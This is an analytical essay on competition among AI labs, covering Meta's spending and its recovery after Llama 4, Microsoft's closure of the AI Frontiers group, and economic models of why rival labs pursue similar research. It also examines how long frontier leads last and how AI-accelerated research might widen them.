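Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the whole year. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Only part of the capital spending went to frontier models, since Meta also uses the same data centers to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

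Meta's spending bought it a competent lab. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of a "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before the launch, so the company took that long to go from an embarrassing release to a model near the frontier. It could probably have spent less. DeepSeek had caught up with far less money, and Meta already had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4. It lacked a team that could use them well, and rebuilding one in a hurry meant bidding against every other lab.

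The financial return is harder to find. Zuckerberg told investors in October that "our investments are paying off", after a quarter in which revenue grew by 26%. That quarter ended twelve days before Muse Wonder came out, so the new model can't have contributed to the growth. The growth shows that Meta can afford the spending, and perhaps that AI improves its advertising, but not that Meta needs a frontier model of its own.

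### Rivals, or management?

DeepSeek alarmed Meta, but it can't fully explain Llama 4. On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out, Zuckerberg told investors that a small Llama 4 model had finished pretraining and that a larger one was going well. The project was therefore well under way before the war rooms could have influenced it. He also said the goal for Llama 4 was to lead, an ambition of his own that would have been hard to meet even without DeepSeek.

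The release date was also Meta's choice. The company had scheduled LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers, for 29 April, and having no new model to show there would have been awkward. But Meta had already delayed Llama 4 more than once, and it held Behemoth back, so its managers were willing to miss a date. They could have released Scout and Maverick as modest, efficient models and left the leaderboard score out of the announcement. Advertising revenue would still have covered Meta's expenses, as search revenue did for Google in 2026.

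In the Financial Times interview, LeCun blamed Zuckerberg's impatience, saying that pressure to move faster had pushed the Llama group toward safe, proven ideas and that this is how a lab falls behind. This explains Meta's failure to produce a reasoning model better than it explains the many untried changes in Llama 4. A more telling detail is LeCun's report that Zuckerberg was "really upset" about the benchmark affair and lost confidence in everyone involved. That suggests his staff had felt they needed to show him better results than they had achieved. Rivals' progress made those results look necessary, but management determined how much bad news employees could safely deliver.

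Llama 4 failed more because of poor execution and the lack of a reasoning model than because of its basic design. Muse Spark Open uses a similar mixture-of-experts design, with about 5% of its parameters active at a time, close to Maverick's 4%.

### Copying the leader or choosing another target

A company that is behind can copy the leader or offer something the leader neglects, such as a low price. Copying tends to be safer technically because others have shown that the method works. But customers have little reason to switch to an equally good model at the same price, which is roughly what Muse Wonder offers at best. A cheap model gives them a reason to switch, though Chinese labs, Google (with its Flash line) and others are also cutting prices.

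Low cost is also less of an alternative than it appears, because Meta trained the cheap Muse Glimmer on data generated by its larger, more expensive Muse Spark models. A company without a strong model of its own would have to train on a rival's answers. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended this kind of distillation in his August essay on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would help any company trying to catch up, but it would also let Meta's competitors learn from Muse.

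Small models are also weaker on unfamiliar tasks, which Meta measured when it launched Muse Wonder. Its researchers compared Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3. At the same score on tasks targeted in post-training, Muse Wonder Full did better on tasks that hadn't been targeted, which the researchers attributed to its larger base model. A small model can therefore look closer to the leader on popular benchmarks than it will be when customers use it.

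Meta's most promising target may be personal agents, where success depends on neither price nor the top benchmark score. An agent that handles someone's errands needs to be reliable and to remember what that person wants, so Meta needs a good model but probably not the best one. Meta's apps already reach an average of 3.64 billion people a day, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, within about two months of its August launch (Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

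## Why rival labs choose the same research direction

Meta got close to the frontier with much the same methods as the labs ahead of it, and Microsoft seems to have taken a similar approach. In early September 2026 it moved AI Frontiers, a research group of about 50 people, into Microsoft AI, the division that trains its large models. Two months later John Langford, who had helped found the group, wrote in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that the group was over and that he had left the company. He described the new leadership's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research".

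Several labs may invest in the same method because each compared the alternatives and found it best. Or each may choose it partly because of what the others are doing, in which case a better method could go untried for years. Economists were studying this problem long before AI labs existed, and their models help show when a race leads to the second outcome.

### What happened to AI Frontiers

Microsoft's research division founded the group in October 2023, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. Langford says he wanted it because, after ChatGPT, a lone researcher with a clever idea was likely to finish late and convince nobody. One person couldn't build conventional models good enough to compare the idea with. The group organized larger projects, including AutoGen, which coordinates AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. In New York, Langford and some colleagues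 worked on the models themselves. One of their designs, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, feeds the results of a model's computation back into it so that it can do more without being larger.

Langford accepts that bigger models make better predictions, and that the returns to scaling are far more predictable than the returns to research. A lab that only scales spends most of its effort on getting and refining data. But he thinks giving up research altogether is shortsighted, and he cites experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, suggesting that a variant of his group's design might match a standard model twice its size.

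The group's own evidence comes from small models. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), models with a billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, did as well or nearly as well as standard models trained on about 50% more data. If that saving held for models hundreds of times larger, it would be worth billions of dollars to a frontier lab, but many improvements found in small models shrink or disappear in large ones.

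Microsoft's account is different. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft wrote on the group's page, updated on 14 September, that the group had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there. That was almost eight weeks before Langford's post, so it isn't a reply to him. Langford also writes that the other founding leaders seem to have reached the same conclusion, so the group may continue under the same name with different people and different work.

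Microsoft's leaders had also promised research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its frontier-model team, said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". In March 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, listed the "next set of research breakthroughs" among the team's goals in Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. He also listed lower running costs, which a design like Langford's would provide. Leaders can easily make such statements without acting on them, and Langford saw the division from inside. But he was there for two months at most, and he may be biased because his own work lost out.

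It's not clear that rivals had much to do with it. Langford blames the beliefs of leaders who came from Inflection, a startup that Suleyman co-founded before joining Microsoft in 2024. Another possible explanation is that Microsoft started late. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing human-level AI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. A company in that position has good reason to master the standard method before trying to improve it, however many rivals it has, though rivals make the delay more harmful.

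### Researchers who left to try something else

Ten current and former OpenAI employees linked competition to narrower research more directly. They told the Financial Times, in the report republished by The Irish Times, that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. It often refused requests for computing power from researchers outside that area, and it gave others too little to find out whether their ideas worked. A lab can reinforce its own beliefs this way, because a method that never gets a proper test stays unproven, and the lab can then refuse it again for that reason. Jerry Tworek left over continual learning during this period, although his dispute with Jakub Pachocki was partly scientific.

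Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models, a larger break with the standard method. These models learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best result. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn about the physical world by watching and handling things.

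His designs predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than every pixel of the next video frame, since most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and useless. Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that had not supplied any of its training data. The result was promising, but the tasks were simple.

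LeCun has also argued that language models can't be reliable over long stretches because their errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that the model can't correct, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding such errors, and the chance for a 10,000-token answer is nearly zero. But reasoning models can correct their mistakes, and coding agents get error messages when their programs fail. The success of coding agents on long tasks is good evidence against this argument. It is much weaker evidence against his argument about the physical world, where some mistakes, such as a robot dropping a glass, can't be undone.

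LeCun is one of several prominent researchers to start a company. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised more than $1 billion, and William Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, leads a company that applies AI to science. Axios reported in November 2025 that many of these startups were working in areas their founders thought the big labs had neglected. Startups may therefore keep developing a method after it loses support at a large lab.

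Unusual research will usually have less compute at a startup than at a large company. By Axios's figures, training one frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon cost nearly $1 billion, so even Sutskever's company could afford only a few attempts. Larger companies may eventually buy the startups that succeed, which gives investors a reason to fund unusual methods. Meta said it planned to work with LeCun's company after he left Meta.

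Some people want to keep language models but change how they are trained. David Luan of Amazon told The Information that the usual order of training makes little sense. He asked why a lab should teach a model about poetry and horticulture if its job will be to write code or handle refunds. Google's and OpenAI's experience with pretraining suggests that this broad knowledge helps a model with unfamiliar problems. Still, Luan's complaint applies to most of the field, since nearly every lab trains its models in the same order.

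### Brockman's case for concentrating

In April 2026, after OpenAI closed Sora, Greg Brockman defended concentrating on one research direction in detail to Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI now considered the debate about how far text models could go settled, and believed they would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human ability in every area. His example was a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution twelve hours later.

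Brockman said OpenAI closed Sora because its models did little for the GPT series. His broader technical argument is that one family of models can do many jobs, including speech, coding and science, so an improvement to the core helps with all of them. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", but said a lab has to choose.

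He explained this with vectors, quantities that have a direction. If a hundred people each take one step in a random direction, their steps mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about ten steps long. If they all step in the same direction, the sum is a hundred steps long. This is a good argument when applied to a single company, where better data, chips and training methods all add to the same model.

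Brockman's case for concentrating on text models is a poor argument for a whole industry doing the same. When rival labs attempt the same discovery, their results don't add up, because once one lab has found a method that works, a second lab's discovery of it is worth little to anyone else. OpenAI could be right to put everything into text models, and the world could still be better off if another large lab didn't. Brockman's case doesn't depend on what rivals are doing, and he also says that a company shouldn't fixate on its competitors, since they will have moved on by the time it catches up to where they were.

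### Two labs and two methods

Two labs can converge on the same approach without either making a mistake. In a simple example, approach A will work with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If an approach works, it works for every lab that tries it. Each lab has enough compute for one approach, the two approaches cost the same, and the prize is worth 1. A lab that succeeds alone takes the whole prize, and if both succeed they split it.

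Suppose the rival has chosen A. A lab that also chooses A wins half the prize whenever A works, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it chooses B, it wins everything when B works and A fails (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), plus half the prize when both work (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075). That comes to 0.225, slightly less than 0.25. The same method gives the lab's expected winnings when the rival has chosen B:

| The lab's choice | Rival on A | Rival on B |
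|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.225 | 0.15 |

A is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both labs choose it. They succeed or fail together, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 0.5. If one of them had chosen B, the chance would have been 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65.

The lab that switched to B would lose only 0.025, while its rival would gain 0.175 because it would no longer share the prize whenever A worked. Someone who owned both labs would therefore move one to B, but under separate owners neither lab has a reason to switch unless its rival pays it to. If B's chance of working were above one in three, one lab would switch without payment. Below that, both stay on A, even though any chance of B working would make it worthwhile for the two labs combined to have one of them try it.

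Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, proved a more general version of this result. They assume two identical firms that choose their projects simultaneously, knowing each other's costs and rewards. The projects lie along a line, and projects closer together tend to have more similar results. Unusual projects, toward the ends of the line, cost more. Only the better result has value to society, and the firm that achieves it collects all of that value.

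Under these conditions the firms choose projects that are too similar. If a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when the firm's own project fails. Society benefits, but the firm ignores this because the benefit goes to its competitor. Dasgupta and Maskin get the same result when research can only succeed or fail and the winner doesn't capture the whole social value. They call their conclusion tentative, and it depends on the unusual project being costlier or less likely to work. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake. If B were as promising and as cheap as A, the two labs would choose different projects.

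Firms that choose similar research can still take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin also show that competing firms often do, and illustrate it with two projects of equal average quality. The safe one gives a result anywhere between 4 and 5, and the risky one a result anywhere between 3 and 6. Suppose the rival has chosen the safe project, and the firm with the better result wins a prize equal to that result's value. Switching from safe to risky then raises a firm's expected winnings from 2.33 to 2.61, a gain of 0.28. The benefit to society, which is the expected value of the better result, rises by only 0.22. The other 0.06 comes out of the rival's winnings. If the risky project costs 0.25 more, the firm will choose it although society would be better off if it didn't. Labs that all build enormous data centers for the same kind of model could be choosing research that is both too similar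 and too risky.

### More rivals can mean more variety

Adding a third lab changes the result of the two-lab example. If all three labs are on A, each expects a third of 0.5, or about 0.17. A lab that moves to B expects 0.2, since it takes the whole prize whenever B works and A fails. One lab therefore moves, and the chance that somebody succeeds rises to 0.65 without any outside help. The more labs there are on A, the more attractive B becomes. If five labs are on A, one of them will move to B as long as B has a better than one-in-six chance of working.

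Fiercer competition between the winners has a similar effect. Suppose two successful labs cut prices until each keeps 0.3 of the original prize instead of 0.5. If a lab's rival chooses A, choosing A is now worth 0.15 and choosing B is worth 0.195, so the labs choose different directions. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found the same pattern in a fuller model. More intense competition led firms to develop more varied projects and duplicate less, while a merger reduced both variety and duplication.

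Letina makes different assumptions from Dasgupta and Maskin. Only one approach will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one, but some are cheaper to develop. Every firm that invested in the right approach gets the innovation, and those firms then compete to sell it. Cheaper approaches attract more competitors, so a firm that expects a price war has reason to pay more for an approach that fewer rivals will try.

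Competition therefore does not always make labs' research more alike. Bob McGrew says business customers can switch easily between frontier models, which should push labs toward different research. On the other hand, demand has grown so quickly that Anthropic and OpenAI could both increase their sales enormously with similar products. If each lab would earn the full prize even when the other succeeds, A is worth 0.5 to each lab and B is worth 0.3. Both labs then choose A because it is more likely to work, and the rivalry does not affect their choice.

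Two features of the AI industry could still keep several labs on one method. The first is copying. Competitors released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's, so a lab that succeeds with B may not keep the prize for long. In the five-lab case, if copying leaves a successful lone lab on B with only 40% of the prize, B needs a one-in-three chance of success to be worth trying, instead of one in six.

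The other is the risk of being the only one to fail. If all five labs choose A and it doesn't work, none of them falls behind. A lab that tries B instead will be the only one behind if A works and B fails, which happens 35% of the time in the example. It might then lose staff, customers and investors. If B has a 0.3 chance of working, a loss equal to about 23% of the prize is enough to keep all five on A. Executives also have their own reputations to protect, and boards are more forgiving of a failure that every competitor shares.

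### Who should take the unusual risk

A lab that is well behind seems to have less to fear from trying B. Suppose it trails the leader by 8 points on some test, and the leader's score stays the same. A safe project is certain to add 5 points, which leaves the lab 3 behind. A risky one adds either 10 points or nothing, with equal probability. The average gain is also 5, but the risky project gives the lab a 50% chance of taking the lead. The leader already has the best position and gains little from a gamble.

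Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, models an indefinite race in which players choose between methods that move them forward steadily and methods whose results vary more. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe method and the trailing player chooses the risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, reach a similar result for patient players and add a condition under which both take risks when neither is far ahead.

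An earlier model, Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), applies more directly to the choice between A and B. Two firms with fixed budgets each choose a path in every period. As in the two-lab example, firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while firms on different paths succeed or fail independently. Any gain for one firm is an equal loss for the other.

A leader who is far enough ahead wants to take the same research path as the laggard, because then the gap can't change. The laggard wants to take a different one, because only a difference in results can close the gap. If paths A and B are equally good, each firm in effect picks one at random. If A is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the laggard takes B more often. The laggard gives up some chance of success to be different, and on average falls further behind. If A is much better,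 both firms choose it.

The large companies in this history haven't behaved like Cabral's laggards. If Langford is right, Microsoft chose scaling when it was behind. LeCun said that when Meta was behind, pressure on the Llama team pushed it toward proven ideas. OpenAI, meanwhile, made its unpopular bet on reasoning before any competitor had a reasoning model.

Rival labs may choose the same research direction because a laggard can watch the leader and copy whatever worked, whereas the firms in Cabral's model choose simultaneously. Meta and Microsoft may also follow the leader because they have large profits from other businesses, which makes a respectable third place worth much more to them than it would be in a zero-sum contest. Cabral doubts that the two-player result carries over to larger races. He compares them to sailing, where the leading boat can match the moves of a single opponent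 but not those of a whole fleet. The startups founded by LeCun and Sutskever fit the model better, since they have no established product to protect and little hope of outspending Google on its own method.

### Easy problems and crowded ones

Labs also choose which problems to work on, and a race can distort this choice even if each lab uses the best method for its problem. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two distortions. Firms race to make easy discoveries, although harder ones would be more valuable. They also favor difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

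Suppose a cheaper way of training models would save each of five labs $1 billion, but rivals would copy it almost immediately. The lab that found it would gain only $1 billion of the $5 billion total. It would gain more by working on something worth $2 billion that nobody could copy, such as an improvement that depends on its own users' data. This may be one reason a method like Langford's, which his group published, has trouble finding a sponsor.

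Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) write in *On the Direction of Innovation* that Bryan and Lemus demonstrate these distortions in a setting where researchers can change projects at no cost and firms in the same race don't duplicate each other's efforts. Ideally, everyone in that setting would work on the most valuable project and move to the next when it is finished, so every lab working on the same project is a problem only if it is the wrong project. Correcting the choice is hard because a fair reward has to depend on discoveries that firms could have made but didn't. In an early version of their abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy.

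Hopenhayn and Squintani study crowding in a model with a fixed number of researchers, many competing firms, and problems whose values everyone knows. The researchers working on a problem share its expected value equally, and each additional researcher raises the chance of a solution by less than the one before. Solving a problem is worth as much to the researchers as to society, so the model leaves out the copying problem in Bryan and Lemus.

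The simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 100 and the other 60. A single researcher solves either with probability 0.5, and two working independently on the same problem solve it with probability 0.75. If both work on the more valuable problem, the expected total is 75. If they split up, it is 50 + 30 = 80. But the second researcher expects 37.5, half of the 75, from joining the first and only 30 from working on the other problem, so the second researcher joins. Only 25 of that 37.5 is new value, and the other 12.5 comes from the first researcher's share.

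The losses grow over time. When someone solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to switch to another, which uses up resources. Researchers also rush to the best problems because no one can reserve them, whereas a planner would know that a valuable problem will still be valuable next year. As a result, competing researchers solve good problems too early and have fewer left for later.

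Coding agents look like such a problem. By 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta were all moving people and chips toward a market that Anthropic had shown to be lucrative. Coding could be the most valuable use of AI and still attract too many researchers. It is reasonable to assume a fixed supply of researchers and chips in the short run, given how much Meta had to offer to hire experienced people. The assumption is weaker over several years, as universities train more researchers and manufacturers build more chips.

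### Herding, or simply the best method?

Labs may instead train large language models because nothing else has worked nearly as well. Langford accepts that bigger models are better, and researchers at competing companies with different cultures have kept reaching the same conclusion. In the simple example, five labs would all ignore B only if its chance of success were below one in six. Agreement among many rivals is therefore fairly good evidence against the alternative, unless they agree because they are copying each other or are afraid of failing alone.

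The best way to find out whether labs are right to drop Langford's design would be to compare it with other designs at equal cost. If labs had trained increasingly large versions and found that its advantage disappeared, they would be right to drop it. But Langford says Microsoft AI never seriously considered his group's innovations. One dissatisfied researcher's account can't establish that, but a record of which experiments the division ran, and how large the models were, could.

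Academics and researchers at labs with no product don't lose customers when they pick an unpopular method, so their choices can also help show whether companies are herding. If these researchers also prefer language models when given enough compute, herding among companies is a less likely explanation. This test is imperfect because researchers copy one another for their own reasons. Dasgupta and Maskin thought that academics, competing to be first, chose projects that were "far too similar".

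Timing could help show whether competition or scientific reasons drove a single company's choices. If OpenAI refused more requests for unusual projects just after a rival's release, with no new evidence about the projects, competition would be the likely cause. The employees' accounts roughly fit this pattern, because they describe the months around Gemini 3's release. But OpenAI's language models were also improving quickly then, which gave the company a scientific reason to put more resources into them.

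When OpenAI surprised its rivals with reasoning models, they adopted the approach quickly, so habit didn't keep them on the old method once there was public proof of a better one. Labs are more likely to miss a method that needs a large investment before it produces any proof. Nobody may ever make that investment, and the historical record won't show what the industry missed. Dasgupta and Maskin make the related point that historians seldom record failures, so the known cases of duplicated discovery understate how much research rivals have duplicated.

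Small tests could avoid much of this loss, and even a selfish lab has good reason to run them. Suppose that in the two-lab example one lab can find out in advance whether B works. If B works, the lab chooses it and expects 0.75; otherwise it chooses A and expects 0.25. Its expected winnings rise from 0.25 without the test to 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the chance that someone succeeds rises from 0.5 to 0.65. A perfect test is worth up to 0.15 to the lab, more than half of its original expected winnings. Real tests are less reliable because results from small models can be misleading, and a lab with hundreds of ideas can't test them all. But competing for the prize gives a lab no reason to skip a small, informative test. If OpenAI gave researchers too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked, it was probably hurting its own prospects as well as the field's.

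## How long a lead lasts and what a lagging lab loses

A lab that rejects a good method often learns of its mistake when a rival releases a better model. How much it loses depends largely on how long it stays behind. Google returned to the top three within months of missing its 2026 release dates, and Meta took about eighteen months to get from Llama 4 to a model near the frontier. Some researchers now think such recoveries may soon become impossible, because the leading lab will use its own AI to improve its models faster than rivals can match.

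### What a lab loses while it is behind

Business customers can leave a lagging lab quickly. Several told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so they can switch when the ranking changes. That flexibility also lets them come back. A lagging lab also has less control over its prices. Interconnects describes a market in which a task becomes far cheaper once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A lab without one of those top models has to sell work that many competitors can also do.

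A lab that loses sales can lose investment and then compute, because it has to commit to data centers long before it knows what it will earn. After OpenAI missed its targets for revenue and users, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether it could pay for future compute contracts unless revenue grew faster, Axios reported. OpenAI's long-term obligations were more than $1.4 trillion in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*. Google faces less of this risk because search advertising pays for its models.

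Researchers are harder to win back than customers. Google lost Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Jeff Dean within about two months in 2026, and Meta's pay packages show how expensive it is to hire researchers of their standing.

There is less evidence that a laggard loses influence over rules and safety practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). By agreeing to this, the four companies helped set a standard for what outside assessors can see. But Meta took part while its models were behind those of the other three, so a lab probably needs to be near the frontier, rather than first, to have this influence.

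Leaders may also push for measures that slow their followers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a two-month campaign against Chinese labs' distillation of American models. Three US security agencies acted against the practice, Anthropic complained about it again, and OpenAI published its first report on its countermeasures. Still, Chinese companies would have little say in American policy even if they had the best models.

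### How often first place changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among released models, first place has changed hands at least seven times in the past two years. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI publishes give six of those changes:

| Model in first place | Company | Since | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 84 |
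| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, then GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | into May |

The seventh change put Anthropic in the lead. Globaia's chart of AI progress, which uses the same index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading in November 2026.

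This count makes the contest look more open than it was. In the year from April 2025, OpenAI's rivals held first place for only 66 days in total, and OpenAI took it back within a month each time. Some of the changes in first place may reflect measurement error. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while Epoch AI's margin of error for Grok 4 spans about ten points. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took first place by more than two points.

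First place in the index was also a poor predictor of sales. Anthropic never ranked first that year, even though Claude Code was winning over programmers and the company was overtaking OpenAI in revenue.

More companies are now close to the leader, which makes a small lead easier to lose. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), one or two labs led its general index for most of the time since late 2022. By mid-July 2026, six labs had a model scoring above 50, from Claude Fable 5 at 60 down to models from Z.ai and Meta at 51.

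### How Grok came back

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, held first place for four weeks in 2025 with its Grok models, then fell into what Axios calls AI's second tier. Early in 2026 Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, which gave it access to much more capital. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index in July, six points behind the leader. In August Grok 4.6 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 59, and came just behind Claude Fable 5.

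SpaceX also agreed to buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion. Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would beat every model then available. But in mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places, so if Grok took the lead, it didn't keep it for long. A portfolio manager told Axios in August that SpaceX and Meta had not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Axios noted that the leaders had stronger models they hadn't released.

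Grok's recovery suggests that a lagging lab can close most of a gap within months if it has enough money. Google, Meta and SpaceX all had another business to fund their recoveries. An independent startup would have found catching up much harder, and xAI gave up its independence to do it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The Chinese startup Moonshot caught up with the leaders on far less money, and other developers of open-weight models have also matched closed models' scores within six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score and the release of the weights of an open model that matches it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November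 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. The gap in points also widened. In October, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index and the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Changes to the index may explain part of this, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released stronger models in between.

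Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training for them, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would experience.

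A single release can also change the lag a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest recorded gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. R1, released the next month, was little more than four months behind by Raschka's measure. The two estimates use different indexes, but most of the improvement is probably real, because R1 added reasoning.

### The argument that a lead will grow

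The case for a permanent lead starts from the claim that AI now speeds up AI research. The leader has the best AI, so it should improve faster than its rivals. That would give it still better AI for research, and the gap would grow until nobody could close it.

There is good evidence for the claim about research speed. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely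 on its own.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of research is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). With the same experiment compute, doubling the speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

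New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI has increased the effective labor of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

The leader's best AI may also be unavailable to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a steady pace of progress with a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Rivals can buy access to public Claude models but can't use the ones Anthropic keeps for its own research. Rivals have unreleased models too, so Anthropic's advantage depends on how much better its private models are than theirs.

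The weakest step is the claim that the leader gains more than its followers. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Suppose the leader did improve at 1.9 times the old pace and a follower at 1.4 times, and the follower started six months of old-pace progress behind. The follower would need 4.3 months to reach the leader's starting level (6 / 1.4). After a year, the leader would have gained 22.8 months of old-pace progress and the follower 16.8. The gap would have doubled to 12 months of old-pace progress, and the follower would need 8.6 months to cover it.

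But 1.4 is not a measurement of any rival's speed. METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because developers differ in how much they tune their models to benchmarks. If the follower had also sped up to 1.9 times the old pace, the gap would have stayed at six months of old-pace progress, a lag of only 3.2 months throughout.

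### What a six-month lag means

METR also measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when METR expects the model to succeed at it half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). On mostly software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

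A follower six months behind on the same trend is 1.67 doublings behind (6 / 3.6), so the tasks its model can complete are about 3.2 times shorter (2^1.67), or 8.5 hours against the leader's 27. That gap can decide a sale, because a customer with a 20-hour task can use the leader's model now but would have to wait more than four months for the follower's.

After another 3.6 months, the leader's model can complete 54-hour tasks and the follower's 17-hour tasks. After 3.6 months more, they can complete 108-hour and 34-hour tasks. The difference has grown from 18.5 hours to 74, even though the leader's tasks are still 3.2 times as long as the follower's and the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. The lead in time would grow only if the follower took longer and longer to match the leader's earlier results.

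A constant lag can still leave a lab further behind in capability if progress speeds up. If the length of tasks AI can complete came to double every 1.8 months, a lab six months behind would trail by 3.3 doublings, and its AI could complete tasks only about a tenth as long as the leader's. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In that case, a constant six-month lead could give a lab a permanent advantage if it could use those months to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

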